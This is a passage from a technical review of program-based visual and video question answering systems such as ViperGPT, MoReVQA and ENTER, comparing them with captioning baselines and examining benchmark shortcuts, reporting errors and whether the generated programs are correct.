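Khandelwal and colleagues looked for differences in scores across the question categories that came with GQA, OK-VQA and ScienceQA, and found no clear pattern. We would expect one if programs suit questions that divide into small checks and language suits questions about the whole picture. The lack of a clear pattern is their most relevant result for the second kind of question.

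They label their breakdown "failure rates", but the figures must be accuracies. For example, BLIP-2 got 63% of the ScienceQA questions wrong overall, yet none of its figures for the listed subjects is above 53%. Some of the figures are listed below.

| Question type | BLIP-2 | ViperGPT | Successive Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: check an attribute | 58 | 67 | 59 |
| GQA: compare attributes | 56 | 56 | 59 |
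| GQA: choose a category | 84 | 53 | 66 |
| GQA: describe the whole scene | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| ScienceQA: US history | 33 | 47 | 43 |
| ScienceQA: geography | 23 | 27 | 75 |

The closest category to a holistic question is GQA's "queryGlobal", which covers properties of the whole scene, such as the weather or the kind of place. ViperGPT scored five points higher than both other systems on it, though one would expect a lower score if programs were bad at questions about whole images. The paper leaves out categories with fewer than 50 questions but doesn't give the number in each of the others. In a category of 50 questions, five points would be two or three answers. A question about the weather may also be answerable from the sky alone.

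The dataset seems to matter more than the type of question. ViperGPT scored higher than Successive Prompting in all 11 OK-VQA categories and in 10 of the 13 listed for GQA, while Successive Prompting led in seven of the eight ScienceQA subjects. But ViperGPT appears to have had all its modules in this breakdown, so the comparison is less even than the one above. The breakdown doesn't support the idea that programs are worse at holistic questions, but it could hide a real difference because it sorts questions by subject or by the operation they ask for. A physics question that depends on one arrow in a diagram would get the same label as one that depends on the entire diagram.

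### The hand-written examples

Designers of these systems influence the programs through worked examples as well as through the choice of functions. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, count 10 to 16 hand-written examples per dataset for ViperGPT. Some examples contain benchmark-specific advice, such as to read a description of clothing as referring to the person wearing it. Stanic and colleagues argue that a system with such examples should not be called zero-shot.

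In a rerun with 16 of these examples, ViperGPT's public code scored 60.5 on RefCOCO, compared with the published 72.0. Without the examples, it scored 46.7, which is lower than the 55.0 that its detector, GLIP, had scored alone. OpenAI had withdrawn Codex by then, so GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the programs instead in both reruns. This change may explain part of the shortfall from 72.0, but it can't explain the 14-point difference between the reruns.

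The public code also contained fallbacks. If a program crashed on GQA, the system used BLIP-2's answer instead, and if a program failed to return a box on RefCOCO, the system returned an average box. These fallbacks are sensible, but the final score includes answers that the generated program did not produce. A reader who sees only the program would not know where those answers came from.

Stanic and colleagues replaced the hand-written examples in the prompt with programs the language model had written itself. They had it write programs for 16 questions with known answers, without any examples, and kept the most successful ones. They also added functions for common operations on space and time, because the language model made mistakes with these. For example, when asked for the second person from the right, it sorted people from left to right and took the second. On RefCOCO, the new functions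 raised the score from 38.4 to 42.3, and the model-written examples raised it to 47.3. The score reached 51.2 when the system also wrote a new program after a crash and lowered the detector's confidence threshold when the detector found nothing. Showing the language model its failed program and the error message worked no better than a fresh attempt.

Their final system used different vision models from ViperGPT, and they also tested those models alone. On RefCOCO, the detector scored 33.5 alone, so the programs added almost 18 points. On GQA, the programs scored only 33.4, while PaLI-3, the vision-language model they could call, scored 40.1 alone. This fits the earlier results, which suggest that a program can add a lot to a detector that can't sort or compare what it finds, but much less to a model that can already take the whole question as input.

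### A retest with newer models

All the models in Khandelwal's study date from 2023 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, ran ViperGPT with GPT-4o as the program writer, a newer detector, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared it with direct answers from Qwen on three tasks in which the question states the rule to apply. The tasks are adding two handwritten numbers, computing the XOR of a row of handwritten zeros and ones (1 if the number of ones is odd), and deciding whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. Each cell gives the accuracy for 3, 5 and 7 digits or objects.

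| Task | Direct answer | ViperGPT | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 27.0 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 |
| XOR | 71.7 / 49.5 / 50.1 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 |
| Shapes and colours | 65.1 / 62.1 / 66.6 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |

ViperGPT was far more accurate than Qwen on shapes and colours but less accurate on addition. Chen and colleagues report that the generated programs were logically correct. They attribute the difference to the detector, which found the coloured shapes reliably but often missed handwritten digits, so Python's addition was correct but used the wrong numbers.

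VLC, their own system, has Qwen read out the digits or describe the objects, then applies the rule with a fixed logical circuit. On the longest additions it scored 52.1%, compared with 1.9% when Qwen answered directly. Qwen could therefore often read the numbers but rarely add them correctly, and exact computation compensated for this. However, people supplied VLC's rules by hand, so no language model had to work out a plan from the question. The shape task also requires no more holistic judgment than counting yellow buses, and a question such as whether a photograph looks posed has no given rule to compile into a circuit.

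## Video questions: a program written in advance against a caption for every frame

In *MoReVQA*, Min, Buch and colleagues (2024), at Google and the South Korean university POSTECH, compared ViperGPT with a captioning baseline on the video benchmark NExT-QA, which Surís and colleagues had not done. They rebuilt ViperGPT with newer models and found that it was less accurate than the baseline. Khandelwal and colleagues had found something similar for images. Min's group then built a system that plans in three stages, also called MoReVQA, which scored higher than both the rebuilt ViperGPT and the baseline.

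### The same models in three systems

Min and colleagues rebuilt the system as ViperGPT+, starting from ViperGPT's public code and the original prompt, which Surís's group shared. They added conditional statements to the example programs so that the generated programs would pick out the right person or object. In ViperGPT+, the vision-language model PaLI-3 answers questions about frames, and Google's language model PaLM 2 chooses the final answer.

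The captioning baseline, Just Caption Every Frame (JCEF), uses the same two models. It takes one frame per second, and PaLI-3 describes each in a sentence such as "a group of people are playing a video game in a living room". PaLM 2 then receives the numbered captions, the question and any answer options. Neither system involves further training.

The four benchmarks differ in clip length and question format. NExT-QA has clips averaging 43 seconds and five answer options per question. EgoSchema also has five options, but its clips last three minutes and come from wearable cameras. iVQA and ActivityNet-QA have open-ended questions. iVQA uses instructional clips of 7 to 30 seconds, and ActivityNet-QA uses clips averaging three minutes. All scores are percentages.

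| Benchmark | Random guessing | PaLM 2 without the video | ViperGPT, as published | ViperGPT+ | JCEF | MoReVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 48.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| iVQA | – | 15.0 | – | 46.6 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 41.0 | – | 49.3 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| ActivityNet-QA | – | – | – | 37.1 | 43.3 | 45.3 |

JCEF beat ViperGPT+ on all four benchmarks, by 2.7, 10.3, 0.6 and 6.2 points. The two large leads are on the open-ended benchmarks. Answer options probably hide some of the programs' failures, because PaLM 2 can often choose correctly among five options even when the program has collected nothing useful. On NExT-QA, PaLM 2 gets almost half the questions right without any video.

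On NExT-QA, JCEF leads by 1.8 points on questions about time and 1.0 on questions about cause. Its overall lead is 2.7 points, so it must be further ahead on the remaining type, descriptive questions. These seem to need a program least, so much of the loss in accuracy may come from programs that complicate an easy question.

The table has no column for PaLI-3 answering directly from the frames, so it shows that captions worked better than generated programs with these models, but not whether either worked better than a direct answer.

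### Why the programs failed

Min and colleagues attribute the failures to planning in a single stage, before any tool has processed the video. The language model can't use the video to interpret an ambiguous question. It also has to write the whole program at once, so the prompt needs long, complicated examples, and they observed that the system overfits to these.

Their main example is the question "why was the cat lying on its back near the end?" The options include "playing", which is correct, and "tired". Shortened, the generated program is:

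```
for number, frame in enumerate(video.frame_iterator()):
    cat = best_image_match(frame.find('cat'), 'cat')
    if 'yes' in cat.simple_query('is the cat lying?'):
        info[number] = cat.simple_query('why is the cat lying?')
answer = video.select_answer(info, question, options)
```

The `if` condition is true whenever the cat is lying down in any position. This happens in frames 3, 8 and 9, near the start, and PaLI-3 outputs "sleeping" as the reason each time. Later frames add "playing", "scratching" and "licking" to the list of reasons. PaLM 2 receives the whole list and outputs "tired".

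This example fits only part of the diagnosis. The program ignores the question's phrases "on its back" and "near the end", which the generator could have used without seeing any frames. The error is a careless translation of the question into code, and a reader can find it by comparing the two.

A fixed plan more clearly caused the error in an iVQA example that asked "what is in the background?" The program first searched each frame for an object called "background". The detector found none, so the program skipped to the next frame every time and never reached the line that would have passed the question to PaLI-3. PaLM 2 received an empty list and answered "water", but the background was rocks. An agent that had seen the first search fail could have dropped that search. The empty list in the trace shows that the answer had no basis in the video.

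The tools may also have been part of the problem. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (2023) describes ProViQ, which also generates programs but gives them tools designed for video. It reports gains of 23% on iVQA and 25% on EgoSchema, and attributes ViperGPT's lower scores to functions that handle single images and don't support reasoning over longer periods. Better tools might therefore help some programs written in advance succeed, although they would not have restored the missing "near the end".

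### Three shorter programs

In MoReVQA, PaLM 2 writes a short program for each of three stages, with a separate prompt for each. A shared memory passes information between them. It consists of a few variables that hold the current wording of the question, the frames still under consideration, the events to look for and the type of question. The cat question goes through the stages as follows:

1. **Event parsing** uses only the question. The program responds to "near the end" by keeping frames 41 to 67 of a video that starts at frame 0. It stores the event "cat lying on its back", labels the question a "why" question, and notes that it doesn't require reading any text in the video.
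2. **Grounding** looks for the event in those frames. One function locates the cat with an object detector and an image-text matching model, and another uses PaLI-3 to check that the cat is on its back. Five frames remain: 42, 44, 46, 47 and 48.
3. **Reasoning** sends PaLI-3 the question about these five frames, now without "near the end", along with supporting questions about what the cat is doing, what its mood is and what surrounds it.

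PaLM 2 then reads PaLI-3's answers together with general captions of 16 frames spread evenly over the whole video, and chooses "playing". If a question is about the order of events, such as why a boy walked to a shelf after playing with someone, the grounding program first finds the earlier event and then searches only the frames after it. The system can also skip a stage, as it did for the question about the background, where it stored no event, did no search and correctly answered by putting the question to PaLI-3 for every frame.

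The recorded steps still don't determine the final choice. PaLI-3 answered "playing" when asked what the cat was doing in frame 42, but "to be petted" when asked why it was on its back in frame 48. Only "playing" was among the options. PaLM 2 made the final choice with both answers as input, and the trace doesn't show how it used them.

MoReVQA's planner also receives less information about the video than the diagnosis suggests. Before any vision model has run, PaLM 2 writes the first program from the question and the second from the first program's output, which is text about the question. In the published examples, it receives a shorter list of frame numbers for the third program, but no description of what the frames contain. The system corrects the cat error mainly by handling "near the end" in the first stage, which doesn't use the video. Its advantage may therefore come as much from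 dividing the work into small, standard tasks as from planning after processing the video. ENTER, the subject of the next section, gives its planner a description of the video first.

### Removing stages

Min and colleagues tested the stages on NExT-QA and iVQA by leaving some out. Without grounding, the system used only the middle frame. Without reasoning, it sent PaLI-3 the question but no supporting questions.

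| Stages used | NExT-QA | iVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (same as JCEF) | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| Parsing and reasoning | 68.3 | 56.9 |
| Parsing and grounding | 68.7 | 57.5 |
| All three | 69.2 | 60.9 |

On NExT-QA, parsing and grounding together provide 2.0 of the 2.5 points that the full system gains over JCEF. On iVQA, neither pair of stages adds more than 0.6 points, but all three together add 4.0.

Two smaller changes show what the shared memory contributes. When the reasoning stage received the original question instead of the simplified version in memory, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on NExT-QA and 3.9 on iVQA. When the selected frames went only to the final answering step, not to the reasoning stage, accuracy fell by 1.2 and 3.9 points on the same datasets. Either change removes almost all of the lead over JCEF on iVQA. The supporting questions to PaLI-3 apparently help only if they are simple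 and about the right frames.

These tests don't isolate the effect of the general captions, which is a more serious gap. The paper reports results for neither MoReVQA without them nor ViperGPT+ with them. On iVQA, MoReVQA leads ViperGPT+ by 14.3 points, but JCEF, which uses only captions, leads ViperGPT+ by 10.3. Captions could account for most of MoReVQA's advantage over ViperGPT+, and the three stages for the rest.

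Min and colleagues also tested whether the grounding stage finds the right part of a video. They used NExT-GQA, a dataset related to NExT-QA that requires a system to locate the relevant segment as well as answer the question. On average, 44.1% of what MoReVQA selected lay within the correct segment. It got both the answer and the segment right on 31.0% of questions, compared with 16.6% for SeViLA, a system whose training included examples of localization. This was good for the time, but too low for anyone who wants to rely on the trace. MoReVQA answered 69.2% of NExT-QA questions correctly. The two sets of questions aren't identical, but the gap between 69.2% and 31.0% suggests that MoReVQA gave the wrong frames as evidence for many of its right answers.

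### EgoSchema as a test of holistic questions

If programs are especially bad at holistic questions, captions should beat them by the most on EgoSchema. Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik (2023) wanted *EgoSchema* to contain questions that can't be answered from a few seconds of video, such as what the "overarching behavior" of two people is. They measured how much video a question requires by its temporal certificate, the smallest set of subclips needed to convince a person that the marked answer is correct. Annotators rejected questions whose certificate was shorter than 30 seconds. In a sample of 100 questions, the median certificate was about 100 seconds of a 180-second clip.

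JCEF's smallest lead is on EgoSchema, at 0.6 points, or about 30 of the 5,000 test questions. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the two systems are effectively tied.

The program and the captions may be tied on EgoSchema because neither extracts much useful information from the video. PaLM 2 scored 41.0 without the video, so the program's evidence added 8.3 points and the captions added 8.9. On iVQA, by comparison, captions added 41.9 points. JCEF scored 49.9 on EgoSchema whether it captioned every frame or half of them. People score about 76%, so the clips contain plenty of useful information that both systems miss.

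The way Mangalam's group made the questions probably explains the high score without video. Language models wrote the questions and all five options from people's narrations of the clips. The group then removed any question that a language model could answer without the narration. This filter removes only the questions that one model happened to guess, and Min and colleagues suspect that the wording of the rest still reveals some answers.

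Later tests also suggest that many EgoSchema questions can be answered without watching the whole video. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, cites results from *Omnia de EgoTempo* (2025) in which a language model with no video scored 31.3% on EgoSchema and a model that saw a single frame scored about 51%, roughly the same as MoReVQA. *Omnia de EgoTempo* also introduced a benchmark, EgoTempo, whose questions require the whole video, and the single-frame model scored only 9.1% on it. The difference in format exaggerates this gap somewhat, because EgoTempo's questions are open-ended, while guessing on EgoSchema would score 20%. Still, *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) uses only filtered parts of EgoSchema because of such shortcuts.

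A certificate measures how much video a person needs to confirm an answer, but a model can often pick the right option from far less. One EgoSchema question is about the purpose of someone's interactions with various objects. ViperGPT+ queried PaLI-3 frame by frame with "what interaction is being done?", got mostly "none" or "unanswerable", and chose "solve a puzzle". JCEF had captions that mentioned books and a drawing, and chose "create a work of art". MoReVQA queried PaLI-3 about the purpose directly, and the output for frame 1, which shows a person at a desk, was "to study". That single frame was enough to get the right answer to a question about the whole clip.

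So the near tie on EgoSchema doesn't show whether programs are worse at holistic questions. The other results don't fit a simple version of that idea, since the largest gap is on iVQA, which has the shortest clips. Clip length doesn't seem to explain the gaps either, because JCEF leads by 6.2 points on ActivityNet-QA, whose clips are about as long as EgoSchema's.

The high score without video also makes gains over older systems on EgoSchema hard to interpret. InternVideo, the best model that Mangalam and colleagues tested, scored 32.1, and PaLM 2 scored almost nine points higher without seeing any video. Much of MoReVQA's lead of nearly 20 points over InternVideo therefore comes from PaLM 2's ability to guess, and ProViQ's large gain may have a similar source.

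### What captions leave out

JCEF is also a program, though a very short one that stays the same for every question. It captions the frames, collects the captions, and answers. Min and colleagues call it a "simple program" on their project page. Its success is evidence against writing a new program for each question, but not against structure in general, since MoReVQA, the most accurate of the three systems, has more structure than JCEF.

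Min and colleagues concede that JCEF is less interpretable than a generated program, because its captions tend to be generic and unrelated to the question. In one video, a boy plays a guitar while a girl sings. Asked what the girl did in the middle, JCEF correctly chose "clap", but none of the captions printed in the paper mentions clapping, and Min and colleagues describe the answer as a guess. MoReVQA also answered "clap", and its trace includes two frames in which PaLI-3 detected her clapping.

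The concession is fair, but the difference is smaller than it sounds, because ViperGPT+ also ends by passing a list of text to PaLM 2, and a reader can't follow the last step in either system. The program's advantage is that it collects evidence for the particular question and lets a reader see where the collection went wrong, such as the condition that omitted "on its back", whereas a caption doesn't show that a detail is missing.

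The models in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, but newer work suggests that captions remain a strong baseline. *CapMem* (2026) found that answering from captions was more accurate on average than answering directly from video, even when both methods used the same frames. The advantage was mainly on long videos. On Minerva-Ego, a benchmark of fine details, a language model using *EgoCaptioner* (2026) captions instead of the video beat every proprietary model tested. This approach works only when the captions include the detail needed to answer the question.

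Captioning a whole video is also slow. In *Decomposing Queries into Tool Calls for Long-Video Keyframe Retrieval* (2026), it took 3.4 times as long as preparing the video for a set of search tools. Captioning is easier to justify when people ask many questions about the same video, because the captions can be reused. In *CapMem*'s experiments, captioning required about 102,000 frame inputs in total, while answering each question directly from the video required about 726,000. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) reduces the work further by writing one caption for about every four minutes of video and returning to individual frames only when the captions can't answer the question. It scored up to 69.4% on the benchmark Video-MME, compared with 60.6% for VideoTree, an earlier system that captioned every eight seconds.

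## ENTER: showing the planner the video first, and asking people to judge the steps

The planners in ViperGPT+ and MoReVQA decide what to look for without any description of the video. *ENTER*, a system from Columbia University and Virginia Tech, summarizes the video first and gives the summary to the language model that writes the program. The team presented an early version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and a full paper in 2025. They argue that earlier program-based systems are interpretable but often ignore the visual data, while systems that answer directly from visual data don't show how they reach their answers. For the full paper, they asked people to judge ENTER's reasoning.

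### A graph of events

A vision-language model begins by describing the video in a paragraph. A language model then turns the paragraph into an event graph, in which each event is a node that lists who took part, where, and with what objects. Links between nodes record that one event started before another, caused it, or contained it. One example in ENTER's prompt is about a protest where people march and the police fire tear gas to disperse the crowd. In simplified form, its graph is:

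```
Protest   contains      Marching, Fired, Disperse
Marching  comes before  Fired
Fired     causes        Disperse
```

The program generator receives the graph, the question and the documentation for a small Python library. For a question about whom the police were firing at, the main lines of the example program are roughly these:

```
event  = graph.find_node("fire", agent="police", item="tear gas")
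causes = graph.get_resulted_in(event)
whole  = graph.get_parent(event)
after  = graph.get_caused_by(event)
info   = {"event": event, "led to it": causes,
          "part of": whole, "happened due to it": after}
answer = select_answer(question, options, info)
```

Here `get_parent` returns the larger event that contains this one, and `select_answer` has a language model choose an option. In the earlier notation, the system first computes a summary G = g(x, q), and the plan becomes z = π(q, G). The generator still writes the whole program before any of it runs, but it can now use the event names in the captioner's output. The prompt requires it to copy those names exactly, which should prevent mistakes like ViperGPT+'s search for an object called "background".

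The summary depends on the question q because the captioner's prompt includes the question and all five answer options, and instructs it to describe the video without answering. This should make the description more relevant than JCEF's captions. But the captioner now does part of the search for evidence, and the trace doesn't show why it mentioned one event and left out another.

The programs are readable, but some function names are confusing. The documentation defines `get_caused_by` as returning the effects of a given event, but in an example about why a man is cutting vegetables, the program labels the function's output as the events that caused the cutting. A generator that imitated this example could pass effects to the answering model as if they were causes, and a reader who trusted the function's name would probably not notice.

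### Three repairs

ENTER can add missing information in three ways. If a program's lookups return no related events, a language model rereads the existing description and builds a denser graph around the missing information. If the lookups still return nothing, the captioner processes the video again with a specific request, such as to describe what a man did after standing up, and the system builds another graph from the new description. The third way is to attach video clips to the relevant events, so that the model choosing the answer receives images as well as text.

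In one example, the question was what a dog did before someone petted it. The captioner had missed the dog's action, so the graph contained only a man sitting on a chair. The third repair retrieved the relevant clips, which showed the dog chasing its tail, and ENTER answered correctly.

On NExT-QA, 63.6% of questions needed no repair, and ENTER got 78.6% of these right. It used the denser graph on 15.3% of questions, the second description on 4.8% and the clips on 20.9%, with some overlap. Accuracy was lowest, at 62.5%, on the questions where it used clips, perhaps because the first two repairs had already dealt with easier cases.

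The repairs start when information is missing, but not when it is wrong. For a question about how two men play an instrument, the correct option was "roll the handle", but the captioner had described the instrument as looking like a guitar. The program found this event, so no repair started, and ENTER chose "strum the strings". Similarly, a program that looked for a video's location found "church", although the video took place in a hallway.

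### Accuracy by type of question

ENTER scored 75.1% on NExT-QA, 5.9 points above MoReVQA. The table also includes Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that answers directly, and VideoTree, which uses captions but no generated program. VideoTree (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) groups similar frames, captions one frame from each group, and splits the groups most relevant to the question into smaller ones. A language model then answers the question from the captions, arranged in time order.

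| System | All | Causal | Temporal | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoReVQA | 69.2 | 70.2 | 64.6 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.4 | 71.9 | 64.1 | 78.1 |
| ENTER | 75.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 79.2 |
| VideoTree | 75.6 | – | – | 83.9 |

The ENTER paper claims larger leads over MoReVQA than the table supports. It lists MoReVQA's scores as 61.3 on causal questions and 61.5 on temporal ones, and reports leads of 16.6 and 6.7 points. Min and colleagues give those scores as 70.2 and 64.6, which reduces the leads to 7.7 and 3.6 points. The lower scores are probably a copying error, since they match those of another system, SeViLA, with the two columns swapped. They are also inconsistent with MoReVQA's overall score of 69.2. Given the 75.6 that the ENTER paper lists for MoReVQA on descriptive questions, more than half of the questions would have to be descriptive to produce that average. *Large Language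 Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) reports that 48% of the dataset's questions are causal and 29% are temporal, which leaves only 23% as descriptive.

Whether ENTER beats VideoTree overall depends on which VideoTree figures one uses. An appendix table in the ENTER paper lists VideoTree at 73.5 overall and 81.3 on descriptive questions, while Wang and colleagues report 75.6 overall. With the higher figures, VideoTree leads by 0.5 points overall and by 4.7 on descriptive questions. ENTER must then lead by less than a point on the other two question types combined.

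Descriptive questions are the closest NExT-QA has to holistic ones. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) explains that NExT-GQA, the version of the dataset with marked video segments, leaves them out because they concern the whole video or have answers visible throughout it. ENTER leads Gemini by 6.0 points on causal questions and 4.1 on temporal ones, but by only 1.1 on descriptive ones. We would expect this pattern if a graph of events helps with order and cause but loses some information about the video as a whole. The evidence is limited, though, because a question whose answer is visible throughout a video may need only one frame.

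The pattern is similar on EgoSchema, where ENTER scored 54.4, slightly above the other program-based systems but below VideoTree (61.1) and Gemini (65.7). ENTER is 4.7 points ahead of Gemini on NExT-QA but 11.3 behind on EgoSchema. As the previous section explained, many EgoSchema questions don't require the whole clip, so the gap may also come from fitting three minutes of activity into one description.

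Newer models score higher than ENTER on NExT-QA without writing programs. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) lists 77.3 for InternVL3-8B, a fairly small vision-language model, and 81.3 after adding its own search method. Models released after 2021 may have seen NExT-QA during training, as *Addressing Blind Guessing* warns about the ones it tested, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the questions.

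### What the graph adds to the captions

To find out where ENTER's accuracy comes from, the team tested it with some repairs removed. They also report results for a version in which a language model answers from the captions without a graph or program.

| Information available | NExT-QA |
|---|---|
| Text graph, no repairs | 63.8 |
| Captions and a language model, no graph | 70.5 |
| Text graph, up to four rounds of repair | 71.5 |
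| Text graph with repairs and video clips | 75.1 |

The first text graph scored 6.7 points lower than the captions, which suggests that the system lost information when it converted a paragraph into nodes and links, or when the program selected from them. Text repairs raised the graph to only 1.0 point above the captions. The other 3.6 points of ENTER's 4.6-point advantage came when video clips were added. Better access to the video seems to explain most of the margin, though a system without a graph could not match clips to events.

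Even the 1.0-point advantage is uncertain because the captions-only version and the graph version used different reasoning models. Replacing GPT-4 with the open model Llama 3 lowers ENTER's score by 2.6 points, so changing the model can affect the score more than the graph did in this comparison.

The results with Llama 3 in place of GPT-4 are better evidence that the structure helps. LLoVi, in which a language model summarizes captions and answers from them, fell by 21.1 points to 46.6. VideoINSTA, another training-free system without generated programs, fell by 14.0 points to 58.3, while ENTER still scored 72.5. A graph and a program may therefore partly make up for a weaker language model. The three systems differ in other ways, including how they describe the video, so the graph may not explain all of ENTER's advantage.

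The team also checked the graphs directly and found that 96.5% of nodes and 87.7% of links were correct. Both rates are high, but a program that follows two links through three events relies on five items. If errors were independent, all five would be correct only about 69% of the time:

0.965³ × 0.877² ≈ 0.69

These rates also leave out events that are missing from the graph. In one video, a man stood near a fight because he was trying to film it. The graph had no event for the filming, and ENTER answered that he wanted to join in. Inconsistent names also cause errors. One graph labeled the same child "Baby" in one place and "Baby girl" in another, so ENTER counted two babies.

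A separate check covers some of these omissions. The event graph contained enough information to answer the question in 92% of cases, compared with 21% for object-level scene graphs, which record objects and their relations instead of events. This supports building the graph from events, at least for NExT-QA, where most questions are about what happened and why. But the text graph scored only 63.8% without repairs, so either the programs and the answering model failed to use much of what the graph contained, or the check was more lenient than the benchmark.

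### Thirty videos

The team had people judge ENTER's reasoning on 30 videos. The judges found that it led correctly to the answer in 20 videos (66.67%) and was interpretable in 26 (86.67%).

With so few videos, both estimates are imprecise. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Judgment | Videos | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning led correctly to the answer | 20 of 30 | 66.67% | 49% to 81% |
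| Reasoning was interpretable | 26 of 30 | 86.67% | 70% to 95% |

The intervals assume that the team chose the videos at random. If it did, the reasoning could be right as little as half the time or as often as four times out of five. With about 400 videos, the first interval would have been roughly nine points wide.

The judges found 26 cases interpretable but only 20 correct, so in at least six videos they could follow reasoning that did not lead correctly to the answer. Neither rating tests faithfulness, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give.

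The paper derives a third figure, 88.89%, by dividing 66.67% by ENTER's accuracy on NExT-QA, rounded to 75%. The result looks like the share of correct answers that also had correct reasoning, which would be:

P(reasoning right | answer right) = P(both right) / P(answer right)

Both probabilities in this formula must describe the same set of questions, but here the numerator comes from 30 videos and the denominator from the full dataset. The denominator should be k, the number of those 30 cases that ENTER answered correctly. Assuming that all 20 cases with correct reasoning also had correct answers, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning is 20/k. That is 91% if k is 22, 87% if k is 23, and 80% if k is 25. A share of 88.89% would require k to be 22.5, which is impossible because k is a whole number. In a random sample of 30, a system with 75% accuracy would usually get between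 18 and 27 right, so the true share could plausibly be from 74% to 100%.

The assumption about the 20 cases may also be wrong. "Led correctly to the answer" could include cases where the steps were sound but ENTER's answer was wrong because of a wrong caption, as with the guitar. Those cases would not belong in the numerator. Dividing the interpretability rate by accuracy in the same way gives an impossible 116%, which can happen when the numerator includes wrong answers. The team could have avoided both problems by counting how many of the correct answers among the 30 had correct reasoning.

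Marked video segments allow a much larger test of part of the reasoning. *DiffGround* (2026) reports that NExT-GQA's test set has 5,553 questions about 990 videos. NExT-GQA's main measure, which *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) defines, counts an answer only if it is correct and at least half of the segment the system selected lies within the marked one. This can show whether a system found the right moment, but not whether it drew the right conclusion from that moment, which human judges can assess.

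### The final choice

As in MoReVQA, a language model makes the final choice, so the code doesn't explain ENTER's answer even when every lookup is correct. Sometimes this model also does work that Python could have done exactly. To count the cats in a video, the example program collects their names in a set and leaves the counting to the language model, whereas ViperGPT's program counted black cats with `len`.

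The prompt for this last call instructs the model to make an educated guess if the information is insufficient, then state that it is not sure and explain what is missing. That explanation helps readers and can guide another search for information. But when the system has attached video clips, it uses a different prompt that requires a single letter and no other text. Attaching clips therefore adds the most accuracy over the repaired text graph but leaves readers with the least explanation, because they can see which clips the model received but not what information it used from them.

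*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify video segments, and sends only the segments that pass to a vision-language model. The paper reports improvements of over 10% on two benchmarks of longer videos, particularly on questions that involve the order of events, cause or several steps of reasoning. A reader can check the rule that selected a segment, but the rule doesn't cover how the vision-language model then reaches its answer.

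## Right answers from wrong programs

Benchmarks compare a system's answer with a label but don't check the program that computed it. The program can be right when the answer is wrong, and vice versa. Here, a program is correct if it would answer its question for any image, provided that its modules made no mistakes. The program that counted black cats was correct in this sense, and its answer was wrong only because its modules made mistakes. A wrong program can also return the right answer, for example by ignoring part of the question that makes no difference for that image. Its steps may be readable and even faithful, but they would fail on another image.

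### How often the program is wrong

*ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of the correct answers on visual reasoning benchmarks came from incorrect programs. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports lower rates on three of four datasets. Wu, Lin and colleagues had CodeLlama, an open code-writing model, write programs in ViperGPT's style and kept the ones whose answer matched the label. They then checked 100 programs per dataset by hand to see how many of those with right answers were incorrect.

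| Dataset | Form of the answer | Wrong programs among those with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | a number | 13% |
| GQA | a word or phrase | 16% |
| RefCOCO | a box in the image | 19% |
| NLVRv2 | true or false | 40% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the high rate on NLVRv2 to its two possible answers, which make lucky matches easy. Suppose that a share w of programs is wrong, that a wrong program still gives the right answer with probability g, and that correct programs always do. Then:

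P(program wrong | answer right) = wg / (1 − w + wg)

If half of the programs are wrong and a wrong program has a 1/2 chance of giving the right answer, as when it guesses between yes and no, a third of the right answers come from wrong programs. If the chance is 1/10, the share falls to 9%. Module errors raise the share because they make some correct programs give wrong answers. The form of the answer may therefore explain part of the difference between the two papers, since *ViUniT* also uses SugarCREPE and WinoGround, two datasets that Wu's group did not use.

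Wu and colleagues also sorted the causes of wrong answers, using 100 examples each from GQA, NLVRv2 and RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO with longer descriptions. Wrong programs caused 49% to 62% of the errors, depending on the dataset. Each share is based on only the wrong answers among 100 examples, but the result agrees with Gupta and Kembhavi's finding that wrong programs were the leading cause of VisProg's errors on GQA. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that wrote the programs with one ten times the size raised accuracy on GQA only slightly, from 43.1% to 46.1%.

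### Testing a program on new pictures

Programmers look for errors like these with unit tests, which run code on inputs with known correct outputs. *ViUniT* automatically generates such tests for visual programs. Each test pairs a new image with the answer a correct program should give.

Suppose the question is "Is the dog on the sofa?" and the language model writes this program:

```
dogs   = find(image, "dog")
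answer = "yes" if len(dogs) > 0 else "no"
```

The program returns "yes" for any image with a dog. The original photograph shows a dog on a sofa, so the answer is right and the benchmark counts it as a success. Three new pictures could serve as tests:

| New picture | Expected answer | Program's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog asleep on a sofa | yes | yes | pass |
| An empty sofa | no | no | pass |
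| A dog on the rug beside a sofa | no | yes | fail |

This program and a correct one give the same answers for the first two pictures, because knowing whether there is a dog is enough to answer the question. The third picture exposes the error by changing only the dog's position, which the program ignores. A set of tests therefore needs pictures like the third, on which wrong and correct programs give different answers. A system could use the results to choose among candidate programs or to ask the language model for a new one.

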